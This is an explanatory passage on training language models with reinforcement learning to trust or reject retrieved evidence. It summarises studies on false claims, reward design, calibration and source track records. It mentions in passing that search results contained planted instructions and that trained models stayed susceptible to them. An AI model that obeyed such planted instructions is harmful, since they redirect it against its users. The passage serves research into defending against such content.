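A model can also learn by trial and error, with rewards for success. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B this way on search results that mixed real evidence with false summaries, outdated facts, bad advice and planted instructions. The model received +1 for a complete, correct answer that used none of the bad material, −1 for using any of it or failing to search, and 0 for anything else. It also lost points for writing too much.

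Training produced small gains. Before training, the model succeeded on 73 of 325 test questions (22.5%). After training, it succeeded on 83 when fixed rules assigned the rewards and on 86 when another model did. Neither gain was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Resistance to planted instructions didn't improve.

The low success rates may be due as much to the scoring as to the model. The model already answered 84.9% of the questions correctly, but the scorer flagged it for using forbidden material on 72.6%. The scorer searched both the reasoning and the answer for forbidden phrases. It made some allowance for nearby words such as "not" and "false", but a model could still fail for quoting a false sentence while deciding to reject it. If the rule-based reward made the same mistake during training, it penalized the model for examining bad evidence.

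Chen and colleagues found a worse problem in their own test after training. The program that built the test could replace a sentence supporting the answer with one that didn't. Fixing this changed the trusted evidence in 233 of the 325 questions, so they discarded the old scores and reported only new ones. Such an error skews a test of selective trust because, when the good evidence is missing, a model that relies on its context looks worse than it is, and one that ignores its context looks better.

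Reinforcement learning has a more basic limit. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied it in a puzzle world where they knew exactly how much trust was right. In 95% of cases, a key can open a locked chest, but each try has a one in five chance of failing by bad luck. In the other 5%, the chest has changed, and only a hammer will open it. After the key fails once, there is a 21% chance that the chest has changed, and after it fails twice, the chance is 57%. The best policy is to try the key twice and switch to the hammer if both tries fail.

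The researchers trained small models from scratch on millions of games by a player who followed these probabilities. The models copied the player almost perfectly, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning then changed these to 10% and 77%. This improved the models' decisions, because they made the better choice more often in both cases. But their probabilities no longer matched the evidence, because a reward for success teaches a model what to choose without teaching it how sure to be.

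It also teaches nothing about an action that the model never tries. When the original games included the switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When they included it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. Some runs learned the 1-in-232 switch when the researchers trained them four or eight times as long.

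This world contains no false claims, but the lesson probably carries over. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted nearly all the false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's first test. If a model rejects false documents that rarely, training will hardly ever reward it for doing so. SCOPE avoids this problem by taking the right answer from a prompt without the false claim. A developer could do something similar by instructing the model to use its own knowledge, then training it to give the resulting answers without the instruction. Such an instruction made Claude reject most of the same false sentences.

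Rewarding correct answers at least avoids favoring either the context or the model's own knowledge in advance. *ReCon* (2026) compares two methods that do favor one, both applied to Qwen2.5-3B. Trustworthy-Alignment encourages answers based on the context, and Knowledgeable-R1 encourages the model to rely on its own knowledge when the evidence is misleading. On one set of questions with conflicting information, they scored 55.2 and 60.2 out of 100, while ordinary reinforcement learning scored 65.0. On a second set, the scores were 35.1, 42.7 and 44.9, in the same order.

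Knowledgeable-R1, which trains a model to favor its own knowledge, beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the problem it was designed for, scoring about 3 points higher on each test set where the context contradicted what the model knew. It fell behind when parts of the context contradicted each other, where a general preference for the model's own knowledge helps least. TRACE, a method from *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), doesn't favor either source in advance. It trains the model on context that may be correct, wrong, self-contradictory or irrelevant, and has it decide whether to use the context or its own knowledge as it writes.

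### What the training examples should vary

A model learns whatever rule fits its training examples. For instance, if every false claim in training is implausible, the model can do well by judging plausibility alone. The experiments suggest that four things should vary separately in training, so that the model can't get the answer from any one of them alone.

The first is the truth of the claim. SCOPE shows why false claims alone aren't enough, but it splits its hints equally between misleading and correct ones, so a hint that names an answer is right half the time. On a yes-or-no question, such a hint has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence. With four options, it provides a little. If the misleading hints were spread randomly across the three wrong options, the ratio would be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 3), or 3. Real answer keys and reference works are far more reliable than that, so a model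 that fully learned to treat hints as this unreliable would trust those sources too little.

No single proportion of true claims would suit every use, since a hospital's database and an open web search contain very different amounts of error. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) therefore proposes giving the system an explicit prior for how reliable its context is, instead of a fixed rule for choosing between the context and the model's own knowledge. It also criticises an existing method that pushes the model harder towards the context the more the two disagree. The size of a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. On the paper's test, it was the same whether the model was right or not, so the method pushed hardest towards the context when the context was wrong.

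Training should also vary how reliable each source is and let the model learn this from the source's track record. In MIST, misleading and correct hints come from matching sources that sound equally confident. This works well for measuring the effect of a false claim, but it means the model can't use the source to tell which hints are correct. A better training set would give sources different track records, and sometimes give the "expert" the worse one, so that a model could do well only by using the record. GPT-5.4 seems to respond more to labels than to track records, so it needs this kind of training. Removing a model's internal sense of authority, as Kumar and Chopra did, can't teach it which sources deserve trust.

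Training examples should also vary whether reports are independent, which Schuster and colleagues did not do when they trained a model to discount repetition. Such examples would be easy to write in pairs. In one example, three reporters each check a figure independently, and in the other, two of them copy the first. The number of documents and their wording could be nearly identical, but the right level of trust would differ.

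Plausibility is the hardest cue to vary because it is usually a good guide to truth. Training should include believable falsehoods, such as a slightly wrong drug dose, and true claims that sound absurd, such as the capture of a foreign president. Without the second kind, a model that gets better at rejecting nonsense may also reject more true but surprising news.

All four should also vary across questions that the model can and can't answer on its own, since trusting a source makes much more sense when the alternative is a guess. With only two levels for each of these five factors, there are 32 kinds of example, and none of the training experiments described here covers more than a few of them.

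The reward matters as well as the examples. If a model gets credit only for the right answer, it has no reason to distinguish a claim that is 60% likely from one that is 99% likely. One solution is to have it state a probability and to penalize the squared distance from the truth:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false

Suppose claims from one kind of source are true 70% of the time. A model that always assigns these claims a 100% probability of being true has an average penalty of 0.30, and one that always assigns 50% has an average penalty of 0.25. Assigning 70% lowers the penalty to 0.21, the lowest possible without more information. An occasional error by a good source therefore does no lasting harm to training, because over many examples the model minimizes its average penalty by matching its confidence to the source's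 accuracy.

The final test should use sources the model never saw in training, with made-up names and new track records. Otherwise the model could pass by memorizing which names to trust.
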